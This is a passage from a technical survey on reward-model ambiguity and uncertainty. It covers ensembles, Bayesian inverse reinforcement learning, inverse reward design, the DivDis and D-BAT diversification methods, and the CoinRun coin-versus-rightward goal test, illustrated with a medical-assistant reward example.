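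Despite their advantage, Skywork models may make ambiguity harder to detect. Fine-tuning on 26 million preferences makes the properties that predicted those preferences easier for a head to use, but it could also weaken properties that made no difference to them, which a new committee might need. RewardUQ does not test this.

### Why an ensemble is not a sample from the version space

In the example with three weights, the version space contains every combination with a + w + l = 2. If no weight can be negative, a quarter of these combinations have a > 1 and give the true ibuprofen reply the higher reward. Two combinations drawn at random would therefore disagree about which reply is better 37.5% of the time.

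Training usually starts with weights near zero and repeatedly changes each one in proportion to how much its property differs between the two replies, rather than drawing weights at random. In the medical dataset, all three properties differ by the same amount in every pair, so the three weights grow together and reach about 2/3 each when the preferred reply leads by 2 points. The falsehood about ibuprofen then leads the truth by 2 − 4/3, or 2/3 of a point. A new seed changes the starting weights, but if these have a standard deviation of 0.05, a member would have to start about eight standard deviations from the average to score the truth higher. A hundred members would almost certainly all score the falsehood higher.

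Real embeddings represent some properties more strongly than others, so training favors a solution that relies more on the stronger properties. If length differs by 3 units wherever accuracy and warmth differ by 1, its weight grows three times as fast and is multiplied by a difference three times as large. Length then supplies 9/11 (82%) of the 2-point lead in nearly every ensemble member. The version space still contains hypotheses that reward only accuracy, but training hardly ever reaches them.

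In this simple model, the data do not constrain some combinations of weights, and the ensemble members differ in those combinations only as much as they did before training. The size of their disagreement therefore depends on how the developers chose the starting weights. Larger starting weights would produce more disagreement from the same labels. A penalty that pulls all weights toward zero would remove this disagreement, so Melikidze and colleagues instead anchor each head to its own starting weights.

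Networks with many layers are less predictable, and D'Amour and colleagues' results show that changing the random seed can change which shortcuts a model uses. But using different seeds does not guarantee a fair sample of the hypotheses that fit the data. Eisenstein and colleagues cite an early negative result with reward ensembles from Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, who suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all shared one pretrained model. Query by committee stops after a long run without disagreement, but the members of an ensemble may agree only because they all learned to reward length.

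## Bayesian posteriors over reward functions

Bayesian methods replace the arbitrary starting weights of an ensemble with explicit assumptions. The developers specify how plausible they find each reward function before seeing any data (the prior), and how probable each human choice would be if that reward function were correct (the likelihood). Bayes' theorem combines the two into a posterior, which gives the probability of each reward function given the data. If A and L fit the medical comparisons equally well, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the posterior as in the prior, no matter how much easier L is for a network to learn.

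Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied Bayesian inference to learning a reward function from an expert's behaviour. In their opening example, the expert keeps taking an action that leads at random to one of three places. The behaviour looks the same whichever of the three the expert values. Earlier methods returned a single reward function despite this ambiguity.

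### The formula

Suppose someone has watched the expert take actions a_1, a_2 and so on in situations s_1, s_2 and so on. With the normalising sum written out, the posterior is

P(R | D) = P(R) × Π P(a_i | s_i, R) / P(D)

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q*(s, a, R)) / Σ_b exp(α Q*(s, b, R))

- R is a candidate reward function, and P(R) is its prior probability.
- D is the list of observed situations and actions, and Π multiplies the probabilities of all the observed actions together.
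- Q*(s, a, R) is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the expert can expect from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards.
- α measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. At α = 0 the expert chooses at random, and at very high values almost always takes the best action.
- The sum runs over every action b open to the expert, so that the probabilities add up to one.
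- P(D) is the overall probability of the data, which makes the posterior add up to one as well.

This assumes that the expert is trying to earn as much reward as possible, rather than experimenting, and behaves the same way throughout. A preference comparison is the simplest case. There are two options and nothing happens afterwards, so Q* equals the reward, and with α = 1 the second line becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

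The prior can be flat or include knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a bell curve centered on zero when most situations probably don't matter, and a distribution with peaks at both ends when a few goals matter a lot. For adventure games, they used a prior in which similar situations tend to have related rewards, because whether a door is locked hardly matters once the player has the treasure.

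### Updating on two answers

A, W and L from the medical example each have a prior weight of one third. The rater sees a correct, curt reply and a false, warm one of the same length. A gives the correct reply a 0.88 probability of being picked, W gives it 0.12, and L gives it 0.5 because the lengths are equal. The rater picks the correct reply. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability and rescaling as before gives the second row of the table.

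| | A | W | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After one answer for the correct reply | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| After a second answer of the same kind | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Third question, again with equal lengths | 0.84 | 0.002 | 0.15 |
| Third question, correct and short against false and long | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

A hypothesis gains weight only if it gave the answer a higher probability than the hypotheses did on average. On the first question the average was 0.5, the same as L's prediction, so L's weight didn't change. By the second question A held most of the weight, which raised the average to 0.69. L still predicted 0.5, so its weight fell. The last two rows show alternative third questions. L's weight falls to 15% after another equal-length question, or to 4% after one that sets accuracy against length with warmth held equal.

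Equal-length questions would eventually make L improbable, because L treats each one as a coin flip and a coin rarely lands the same way ten times running. But only a question in which the lengths differ can rule out that length matters. Consider a reward function that gives 1.5 points for accuracy, 1 point for length and −0.5 for warmth. On the original training pairs, the preferred reply leads by 1.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 2 points. On the equal-length question, the correct reply scores 1.5 and the false one −0.5, again a lead of 2. This mixed hypothesis and A make identical predictions on every question so far, so a thousand more of the same kind would not change the ratio of their probabilities. Their predictions differ when the correct reply is short, the false one is long and both are equally warm. A still gives the correct reply a 0.88 probability of being preferred, but the mixed hypothesis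 gives it 0.62.

### Sampling by random walk

Computing the posterior is easy with three hypotheses. But with 100 situations and ten possible rewards for each, there are 10^100 reward functions, too many for any computer to list. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, instead samples them with a random walk.

1. Place the possible reward functions on a grid, start at a random point, and compute the best policy for that reward function.
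2. Pick a neighbouring point at random.
3. Check whether the current policy is still the best one under the new reward function, and update it if not.
4. Compare the two posterior probabilities. If the neighbour is more probable, move there. If it is a third as probable, move there with probability one third.
5. Repeat, recording the positions.

Over a long run, the walk spends time at each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. The recorded positions are therefore random draws from the posterior, which query by committee needed and ensembles do not provide. P(D), which is very hard to compute, cancels out of the comparison in step 4. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, for a flat prior and with rewards scaled down as the number of situations N grows, the number of steps needed rises only in proportion to N².

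They tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 situations, using two kinds of imperfect simulated expert: one that had not finished learning and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The average of the samples was closer to the true reward than an earlier inverse reinforcement learning algorithm's answer, and the resulting policies were also better.

A posterior can also show how one reward depends on another. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) sampled a posterior for a three-by-three grid in which an expert walks to a goal square worth 10 points. The samples included both positive and mildly negative values for the goal. An expert might head for that square because it is good, or because reaching it ends the episode and everywhere else is worse. The goal was negative only in samples where other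 squares were negative too, a dependence that separate error bars for each square would not show.

### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that even a hand-written reward function is only evidence about what its designer wants, and that how to interpret it depends on the situations the designer had in mind. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while preferring dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function implies some arbitrary value for it, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive straight into lava.

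Their assumption is that a designer is likely to write a reward function if it produces good behaviour in the environment she designed it for:

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β × E[w · φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the written reward function and w the intended one, both as lists of weights. M is the training environment, ξ is a path the robot takes there when it follows w̃, and φ(ξ) counts the features of that path, such as steps on grass. The expectation is the true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces, and β measures how good Alice is at design. The training environment has no lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour. w̃ therefore gives no information about the intended weight on lava, and the posterior for that weight stays as wide as the prior.

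The same reasoning applies if the medical assistant's developer writes L because longer replies were better in every case she looked at. A and W would have picked the same replies in those cases, so inverse reward design gives all three equal support, even though she wrote L.

To turn this likelihood into a posterior, the robot also has to work out how well every other rule Alice might have written would have performed, which requires solving a planning problem for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One compares her rule with a random sample of alternatives. The other runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if Alice had given β demonstrations of the behaviour her rule produces.

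How the robot uses the posterior matters as much as having one. Ramachandran and Amir had proved that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the best policy for the average reward function, so the spread of the posterior has no effect on a robot that minimises expected loss. Suppose three samples from the posterior put lava at −10, 0 and +10, and a shortcut across one square of lava saves four points' worth of walking. The shortcut gains 4 points on average, so this robot takes it. In the worst sample the shortcut loses 6 points, so a robot that plans for the worst sample goes around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose cautious planning. In simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava, their robots drove into it much less often than robots that took Alice's rule literally, even with no lava detector and only 50 raw sensor readings. All the methods did worse when Alice's rule relied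 on a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target.

Worst-case planning, like an ensemble, needs a common reference point for its samples, because a constant added to one sample's rewards could make it look like the worst. The best results came from setting the reward for average behaviour in the training environment to zero. Worst-case planning also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who give this example, expected it to be better to use the posterior to ask the designer follow-up questions.

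Two later papers build on the idea. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward function for each of several environments and treats them all as evidence about one intended reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the intended reward need not be one the designer could have written, so a simple reward function can be evidence about a more complicated intended reward.

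### Scaling up

Each step of PolicyWalk may require a new plan, because Q* depends on the best behaviour under the new reward function. In a video game, a single plan can take hours of training, and PolicyWalk needs thousands of plans. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this repeated planning the most important of three obstacles. The early methods also assumed that rewards were weighted sums of hand-made features and that the states could be enumerated.

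Bajgar, Abate and colleagues removed the planning step by turning the calculation round. Their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes the Q-values and works out the reward from them:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the best Q* in the next situation)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. This takes one line of arithmetic, whereas going from R to Q* means solving the whole task. They timed both algorithms per effective sample, which allows for the fact that successive positions on a walk resemble each other.

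| Squares in the grid | PolicyWalk | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 seconds | 0.20 seconds |
| 36 | 9.0 seconds | 0.71 seconds |
| 144 | 246 seconds | 0.77 seconds |

At these rates, drawing a thousand samples for the largest grid takes almost three days with PolicyWalk and 13 minutes with ValueWalk. ValueWalk still took 2 to 19 hours on simple control problems such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft.

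Variational methods give up exact sampling. They pick a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves with an adjustable mean and width for each reward, and search for the member q closest to the posterior. In practice they maximise

E_q[log P(D | R)] − KL(q ‖ P(R)).

The first term is high when reward functions drawn from q explain the data well. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises q according to how far it has moved from the prior. Gradient descent can optimise both in one training run, and Chan and van der Schaar's version, AVRIL, took 1 to 5 minutes on the control problems that took ValueWalk hours.

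AVRIL is fast, but it learns a single estimate of the Q-values and ties the rewards to it, so its posterior is much too narrow. On the three-by-three grid, Bajgar and colleagues found that AVRIL's range for some squares was about a quarter as wide as ValueWalk's, and that it gave the true rewards of the goal and the obstacle extremely low probability. This error is especially serious because a posterior that is too narrow hides the ambiguity the method is meant to find.

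In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the posterior quickly without making it too narrow. Their method, QVIRL, learns a joint Gaussian distribution over Q-values, including their covariances, and derives the distribution over rewards from it. They tested it on 100 random eight-by-eight grids, with five demonstrations of up to five steps each. The 90% intervals from QVIRL and ValueWalk contained the true reward about 90% of the time, compared with 52% for AVRIL. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and perfect behaviour scores 100, policies trained on the posterior mean reward scored 75 for ValueWalk, 71 for QVIRL and −22 for AVRIL.

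In Lunar Lander, QVIRL reached roughly expert performance with fewer demonstrations than its competitors, though they caught up by 15 demonstrations. When QVIRL chose the starting points for new demonstrations using scores based on information gain or value at risk, it did much better than with random starting points. It also learned two Atari games from raw screen images, scoring 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for a leading method that learns only one estimate.

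The 90% figure shows that QVIRL approximates the posterior well, but leaves open whether that posterior would be right about a person. The simulated experts chose according to the same formula that QVIRL assumed, and QVIRL received the correct value of α. In the grids, the researchers also drew the true rewards from the prior. Under those conditions, an exact posterior is guaranteed to have correct intervals.

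For language models, the main difficulty is the reward model's billions of weights, rather than planning. Chan and van der Schaar note that a likelihood built on pairwise preferences takes much less computation. For two chatbot replies, it needs only the difference between their scores. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) adapts AVRIL's approach. The Bayesian linear head in RewardUQ instead puts a posterior over only the last layer.

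### When the truth is outside the model

As with query by committee, the true reward function has to be among the starting hypotheses. If it is missing, the posterior still assigns all the probability to wrong ones, and more data can narrow the posterior instead of widening it.

Suppose raters want accuracy, but the prior contains only W and L, at 50% each. The developers ask 25 questions, each pairing a warm, short reply with a curt, long one, and chance determines which of the two is correct. The raters always pick the correct reply, so each answer is equally likely to favour W or L. Each answer multiplies the odds by 0.88/0.12, or about 7.4, in one direction or the other, and 25 answers cannot split evenly. A 15–10 split, which is not unusual, gives odds of 22,000 to 1. There is a 69% chance that one hypothesis finishes at least three answers ahead, which gives it more than 99% of the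 posterior weight. The posterior has then settled on one of two wrong hypotheses by chance, and a search for disagreement would find almost no questions worth asking.

Developers can detect this case by checking W's predictions against the answers. If W were right, it should have predicted about 22 of the 25 correctly, but it predicted 15.

A wrong likelihood is harder to catch. Suppose the prior gives A and W 50% each, and the rater wants accuracy but believes whatever a kind reply claims about drug interactions. After the rater picks the warm but false reply three times, the odds in favour of W reach 400 to 1. W also passes the prediction check, because it correctly predicts this rater's choices. The formula allows only for random mistakes that cancel out over time. Lowering α slows the shift towards W but doesn't reverse it. With α halved, six such choices produce the same odds as three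 did before.

Researchers have looked more closely at the value of α than at its form. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) says that work in the field usually assumes α is known. The QVIRL researchers tested wrong values of α on simulated experts ranging from random to optimal, and found that slightly underestimating the expert was safer than overestimating. With very little data, deliberate underestimation gave the best results. They suggest inferring α along with the reward, which would help with careless raters but not with misinformed ones.

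A broader prior is one response to the problem of missing hypotheses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that their method needs a prior that covers something close to the true reward. If their robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would capture what Alice wants. Richer features help, as the experiment with 50 raw sensor readings suggests, but they also add uncertainty to the posterior and give the developers more to ask about.

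The reply to the objection about the likelihood is that the Bayesian framework accepts any model of how people choose. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues list several alternatives to the standard formula, including experts who are rational apart from occasional lapses or who have specific kinds of irrationality. In the medical example, the developers could give equal weight to three hypotheses: the rater wants accuracy and knows the facts, the rater wants accuracy but believes kind replies, or the rater wants warmth. When the rater picks the warm falsehood, the weights become 6%, 47% and 47%. The total weight on accuracy is then 53%, compared with 12% in the two-hypothesis model. More answers of the same kind will never separate the last two hypotheses, but the posterior now shows that the question is open, and the developers can find out whether the rater knows about the drug interaction.

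## Training hypotheses to disagree, then choosing among them

When several rules fit the labels, training a neural network usually produces the simplest one, and training it again with a new seed usually produces the same rule. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias, and it is one reason ten ensemble members may all reward length. A posterior would include the other rules, but sampling from it takes too much compute for a large network. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) instead penalised hypotheses during training for making similar predictions, then used a few labels to choose one.

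The running example is a classifier that learns from photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background both fit these photographs perfectly. One labelled photograph of a cow in a desert would show which rule is right. The labelled data contain no such photograph, but the developers may have unlabelled photographs from the place where they plan to use the classifier, including some of cows in deserts.

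### The DivDis objective

The method, called DivDis, uses a labelled source set and an unlabelled target set. As in the cheap ensembles described earlier, several heads sit on one shared network, but DivDis trains that network together with the heads instead of freezing it. The network can therefore learn to represent a feature more strongly than it did at first. Training minimises

Σ_i CE(f_i) + λ1 Σ_{i≠j} I(f_i, f_j) + λ2 Σ_i KL(p(ŷ_i) ‖ p(y)).

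- CE(f_i) is the prediction error of head i on the source set, measured as cross-entropy. It keeps every head consistent with the labels.
- I(f_i, f_j) is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target set, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. It equals KL(p(ŷ_i, ŷ_j) ‖ p(ŷ_i) p(ŷ_j)) and is zero when the predictions are statistically independent.
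- The last term compares how often head i predicts each label on the target set with the expected frequencies p(y), which developers can take from the source labels.
- λ1 and λ2 set the strength of the two penalties. λ1 was 10 in most of the experiments.

The third term prevents a head from collapsing to a single answer. A head that labels every target photograph a cow has zero mutual information with every other head, because its answer never varies. It could therefore fit the source labels and satisfy the second term without having learned anything about camels in new places. If the developers expect half the target animals to be camels, the third term penalises this head heavily.

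Each training step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one, because the network processes a batch of target inputs as well as a batch of source inputs.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on points in a plane, with labels that fitted both a left–right rule and an up–down rule. Two heads learned nearly the same rule for about the first 100 steps and then separated, each relying on a different coordinate. In a version with three coordinates, independently trained models used all three about equally, like the reward models in the earlier example whose three weights all grew to about 2/3. The DivDis heads came much closer to using one coordinate each.

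### Why the heads should be independent, not opposite

Penalising agreement directly, instead of mutual information, can produce two heads that disagree on every target input while using exactly the same feature. This could happen, for example, if the medical assistant's target set contains pairs of replies in which accuracy and length vary independently.

| Share of target pairs | First reply, compared with the second | Accuracy head | Length head | Reversed accuracy head |
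|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | more accurate, longer | first | first | second |
| 25% | more accurate, shorter | first | second | second |
| 25% | less accurate, longer | second | first | first |
| 25% | less accurate, shorter | second | second | first |

The reversed head disagrees with the accuracy head on all four rows, while the length head disagrees with it on only two. But the accuracy head's answer determines the reversed head's, so their mutual information is 1 bit, the same as for two identical heads. The length head's answer is independent of the accuracy head's, so their mutual information is zero. The objective therefore favours a pair of heads that rely on different properties.

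A reversed head also has to fit the source labels, so it must use accuracy one way on source pairs and the opposite way on target pairs. A flexible network can do this if some feature, such as the formatting of the prompt, reveals which set a pair comes from.

### Choosing a head

After training, DivDis ranks the target inputs by

Σ_{i≠j} |f_i(x) − f_j(x)|,

the total distance between the heads' predicted probabilities. If three heads give a reply a 90%, 80% and 20% chance of being preferred, the distances are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6, for a total of 1.4. A person labels the m inputs with the highest totals, and the developers keep the head that gets the most of them right.

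Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels to choose a head, but one was enough on a set of images that each joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In the source set, every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so the heads could rely on either half of the image. Labelling random target images also worked, with up to 32 labels. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced each head worked too, without any target labels. One head's map highlighted the digit and the other's the vehicle, so a person who knew the task was about vehicles could pick the right head from a single source image.

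When the examples to label are chosen at random, 2(ln 2N − ln δ)/Δ² labels are provably enough to find the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. With two heads, a difference of 50 percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 35 labels. With twenty heads and the other values unchanged, it gives about 54. Choosing among more hypotheses therefore takes few extra labels, provided that one of them is right.

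### What the experiments found

The main test used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Lee and colleagues removed the exceptions from the training set so that every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. An average can hide the failure of a shortcut. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) similarly found that, on benchmarks, better accuracy on familiar data often goes with better accuracy on unfamiliar data only because researchers average over mixed examples, and that the pattern fails on coherent subsets.

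A plain ensemble of two models reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%, well below the 50% that guessing would give, because the background is misleading for a waterbird on land. Using queries to choose the better member raised this only to 36.0%, because neither member had learned to recognise the birds well. DivDis reached 82.4%, or 77.5% without the term against collapse. Since the plain ensemble had the same selection step, the gain must come from training the heads to differ.

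With four target labels, DivDis also did better than two fine-tuning methods that used 128. One added the labelled examples to the training set, and the other used them to refit the network's last layer. Neither used the unlabelled target photographs, so the comparison shows how much unlabelled data can reduce the need for labels, but it is weaker evidence of how DivDis compares with other methods that use the same photographs.

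DivDis also did better than the other methods on text. The task in MultiNLI is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "no" and "never" are a shortcut to "contradicts". When the shortcut was fully correlated with the label, worst-group accuracy was 71.5% for DivDis, 40.5% for the best other method and 22.8% for ordinary training.

DivDis did worse on the standard version of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. It reached 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for a rival method, JTT. However, JTT had been tuned on worst-group accuracy, which requires labels for the shortcut as well as the answer. When tuned on average accuracy, JTT fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%. Developers who know what the shortcut is can do better with a method that uses this knowledge. Lee and colleagues also made four fully correlated versions of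 CelebA, and DivDis had the best worst-group accuracy on three of them. On the fourth, where the label was wavy hair and the shortcut was high cheekbones, even ordinary training beat it, by 71.9% to 67.1%.

A harder test combined four images into one. The images came from datasets of increasing difficulty, and each predicted the label. Four heads found rules that were 99.4%, 75.1%, 66.1% and 53.4% accurate, from the easiest image to the hardest. Training directly on the hardest image gives 68.7%, so the heads had barely found its rule. Accuracy in a medical reply could be similarly hard for heads to find, since it is much harder to detect than warmth or length.

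### D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method at the same time. Their D-BAT trains separate models one after another. The first learns from the labels in the ordinary way. The second learns from the same labels, with an added penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled inputs:

−log[ p1(0) p2(1) + p1(1) p2(0) ],

where p1(0) is the first model's probability for answer 0, and so on. If the first model is 90% sure of an answer and the second is 90% sure of the same one, the penalty is 1.71. If the second is 90% sure of the opposite answer, it is 0.20.

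This is the direct penalty on agreement that DivDis avoids, but it works with the right unlabelled data. Pagliardini and colleagues proved this for a simple case in which colour and shape both predict the label perfectly and the first model uses colour. The unlabelled set contains only inputs where colour and shape conflict. Because there are only two possible labels, a second model that disagrees with the colour rule on these inputs must agree with the shape rule, so it learns shape.

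On handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label, ordinary training reached 12.3% accuracy once the colours became random, and the better D-BAT model reached 90.2%. On joined images of digits and vehicles, ordinary training reached 50.0% and the better D-BAT model 73.3%, but D-BAT's accuracy dropped to 58.0% when the unlabelled images showed animals and other objects in place of cars and trucks. On tumour images from a new hospital, D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from that hospital and to 88.8% with images from a different one.

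D-BAT also made ensembles less confident about unfamiliar images. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four models on half the categories in an image dataset, then showed them images from another dataset. Plain ensembles often gave their chosen category a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 0.7. D-BAT lowered accuracy on the training categories by less than one point.

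Training one model at a time keeps the simplest rule in the set, which is useful because that rule may be the right one. When Pagliardini and colleagues trained both models together, they tended to get two complicated rules. They also warn about the reversal problem, in which the second model can learn to recognise the unlabelled data and flip its answers there, if that is easier than learning a second feature. The penalty strengths that gave them good results ranged from 1 down to one millionth, with smaller values for larger networks and for unlabelled data that resembled the training set.

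### The unlabelled data and the network

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared D-BAT and DivDis while varying the share of unlabelled inputs on which the shortcut and the true rule agree. D-BAT worked best when this share was zero, and DivDis when it was 50%, the share at which two balanced rules are independent. Away from these points, accuracy on the digit-and-vehicle images fell by up to 30 percentage points. At 100% neither method can work, since nothing in the unlabelled data distinguishes the shortcut from the true rule.

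This makes the original Waterbirds result look less general. Lee and colleagues used the validation set as their unlabelled target data, and in that set half the birds of each kind appear on water and half on land. DivDis therefore reached 82.4% under almost ideal conditions.

The choice of network mattered nearly as much. Replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and no combination was best on both datasets Benoit and colleagues tried. A network's score on a standard image benchmark did not predict its performance. In another experiment, they kept the training images fixed and changed only the unlabelled ones. With one unlabelled set, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a simple layered network and 56.7% using ResNet18, a convolutional network. With the other, the simple network fell to 55.4% and ResNet18 rose to 77.0%.

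Adding hypotheses did not help on fully correlated Waterbirds, where DivDis, using the second-best network, scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. Lee and colleagues had found that four heads beat two on their four-image task, but that task had four features to find, while Waterbirds has two obvious ones.

Benoit and colleagues also explain why training more hypotheses is not enough to solve the problem. A sufficiently flexible network can fit the training labels while labelling the target inputs in any way. Twenty target inputs with two possible answers each have about a million possible labellings. For n inputs, the researchers proved that there can be 2n − 1 hypotheses, any two of which agree on at most half the inputs, with none more accurate than a coin flip. In practice the methods do better because some rules are easier for networks to learn than others. This simplicity bias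 keeps an ordinary ensemble from finding the second-simplest rule, but once a penalty excludes the simplest rule, it makes the second-simplest more likely to appear than one of the many meaningless alternatives.

Benoit and colleagues assume throughout that selection always picks the best available hypothesis, so the drops come from the first stage. Later researchers have tried to make that stage less dependent on the unlabelled data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* describes DiffDiv, which uses an image generator to produce new combinations of features for the ensemble to disagree about, even if those features always occurred together in training. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) also work on fully correlated data in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, where they train concepts that fit the labels but disagree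 selectively on unlabelled inputs.

### From photographs to pairs of replies

A reward model outputs scores rather than categories, but the Bradley–Terry model turns a head's scores for two replies into the probability that a person prefers the first. The DivDis objective and selection score can use this probability as f_i.

However, a reward head can collapse in a different way, by giving every unfamiliar reply the same score, which makes every prediction 50%. It cannot always prefer the first reply, because swapping the replies swaps its prediction. When every prediction is 50%, the head's mutual information with any other head is zero and its predictions are perfectly balanced, so neither DivDis penalty prevents this collapse. Developers would have to check that heads make definite predictions on target pairs, or add a term that encourages such predictions. D-BAT's penalty already encourages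 them to some extent. If the first model is 90% sure, the penalty is 0.69 for a second model at 50%, compared with 0.20 for one that is 90% sure of the opposite preference.

The target set becomes a collection of prompts that users are likely to write, with pairs of replies that the policy might give. These replies change during training, and heads that disagreed usefully about earlier replies may agree about the new ones. The developers therefore need to collect new pairs and retrain the heads.

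Ordinary samples from a policy may also be far from ideal for either method. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* gives a 2025 formula for how often two properties favour different replies in a pair. If the properties are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

| Correlation between accuracy and length | Pairs in which they conflict |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
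| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% |

At a correlation of 0.9, an accuracy head and a length head agree on 86% of target pairs and have a mutual information of about 0.41 bits. The DivDis penalty pushes training away from this pair of heads, even though it is the pair the developers need. D-BAT pushes the second model to contradict the first on all the pairs, including the 86% where both properties favour the same reply. Weaker penalties would do less damage, but they would also push training less strongly towards a second rule.

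The developers could rebalance the target set so that long replies are accurate only half the time, but they would first have to suspect that length was a problem. Lee and colleagues knew about a similar shortcut before their test on chest X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain in place, so a classifier could learn to detect the drain instead. The researchers chose unlabelled images so that half showed drains. Among patients without a drain, the chance that the classifier ranked a sick patient above a healthy one rose from 0.717 to 0.737, a modest gain even with the shortcut known in advance.

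DivDis treats two rules as equivalent if they give the same answers on every target input, so it cannot detect an ambiguity between them. If none of the medical replies contains a convincing falsehood, A and B make identical predictions, and no penalty on the heads can separate accuracy from what the rater would believe. The target set also determines which minor differences the heads may pick up, and the objective doesn't check whether people care about them.

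With human preferences, unlike bird photographs, people can disagree about the right label. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) compared training terms that preserve disagreement between ensemble members with terms that suppress it, and found that the better choice depended on how the annotators disagreed. In a reward model, two heads might represent two readings of what one group wants, or two groups that want different things. Choosing the more accurate head makes sense only in the first case.

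Some researchers have tried to avoid shortcuts without learning several hypotheses. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* presents DIAL, a 2025 method that uses unlabelled target data to learn one reward model whose internal features work on both the source and target datasets. In one test, models had to pick the odd one out of five foods. A model trained only on lists with four fruits could learn to pick whatever was not a fruit, and such models often did no better than chance on other foods. DIAL learned the intended rule. Pagliardini and colleagues object to invariance as a general solution, because a classifier that labels both a crane and a porcupine "crane" is invariant but wrong. With a single model, developers also have no second prediction to compare with the first.

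Another option is to ask people to explain their preferences. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that ordinary reward models improved only slightly in its experiments as the number of comparisons rose from 200 to 2,000, and attributes this to the extra comparisons reinforcing the same shortcuts. Its own method, which used stated reasons to separate the relevant features from the rest, kept improving with more data. That method requires people to explain their choices, while DivDis needs only labels for a few well-chosen inputs.

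### Tests on rewards

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a reward function in a video game. Armstrong and one co-author, Rebecca Gorman, worked at Aligned AI, a company that develops what it calls concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept learned in training to situations where its usual features no longer occur together. In the game, also called CoinRun, an agent crosses a level full of lava and monsters to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same rewards.

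The researchers trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the new levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% achieved by a simple policy that moved right and jumped at random. The standard agent ran past coins and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

Their alternative used a proprietary algorithm, also called ACE. An agent explored 50 of the new levels without rewards, and the algorithm compared images from these levels with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training. It produced two reward hypotheses, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person could then look at a typical high-scoring image for each hypothesis and choose the one with the coin. After this single choice, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the selected reward.

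| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard | 59.13% |
| ACE, averaging both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The agent that averaged the two hypotheses tried to satisfy both, so it did better than the standard agent even without a human answer. Having a human choose between the hypotheses added another 6 points. Armstrong and colleagues also showed the ACE agent turning back for a coin in a level where the standard agent stayed at the wall, which is more direct evidence about its goal than the average results.

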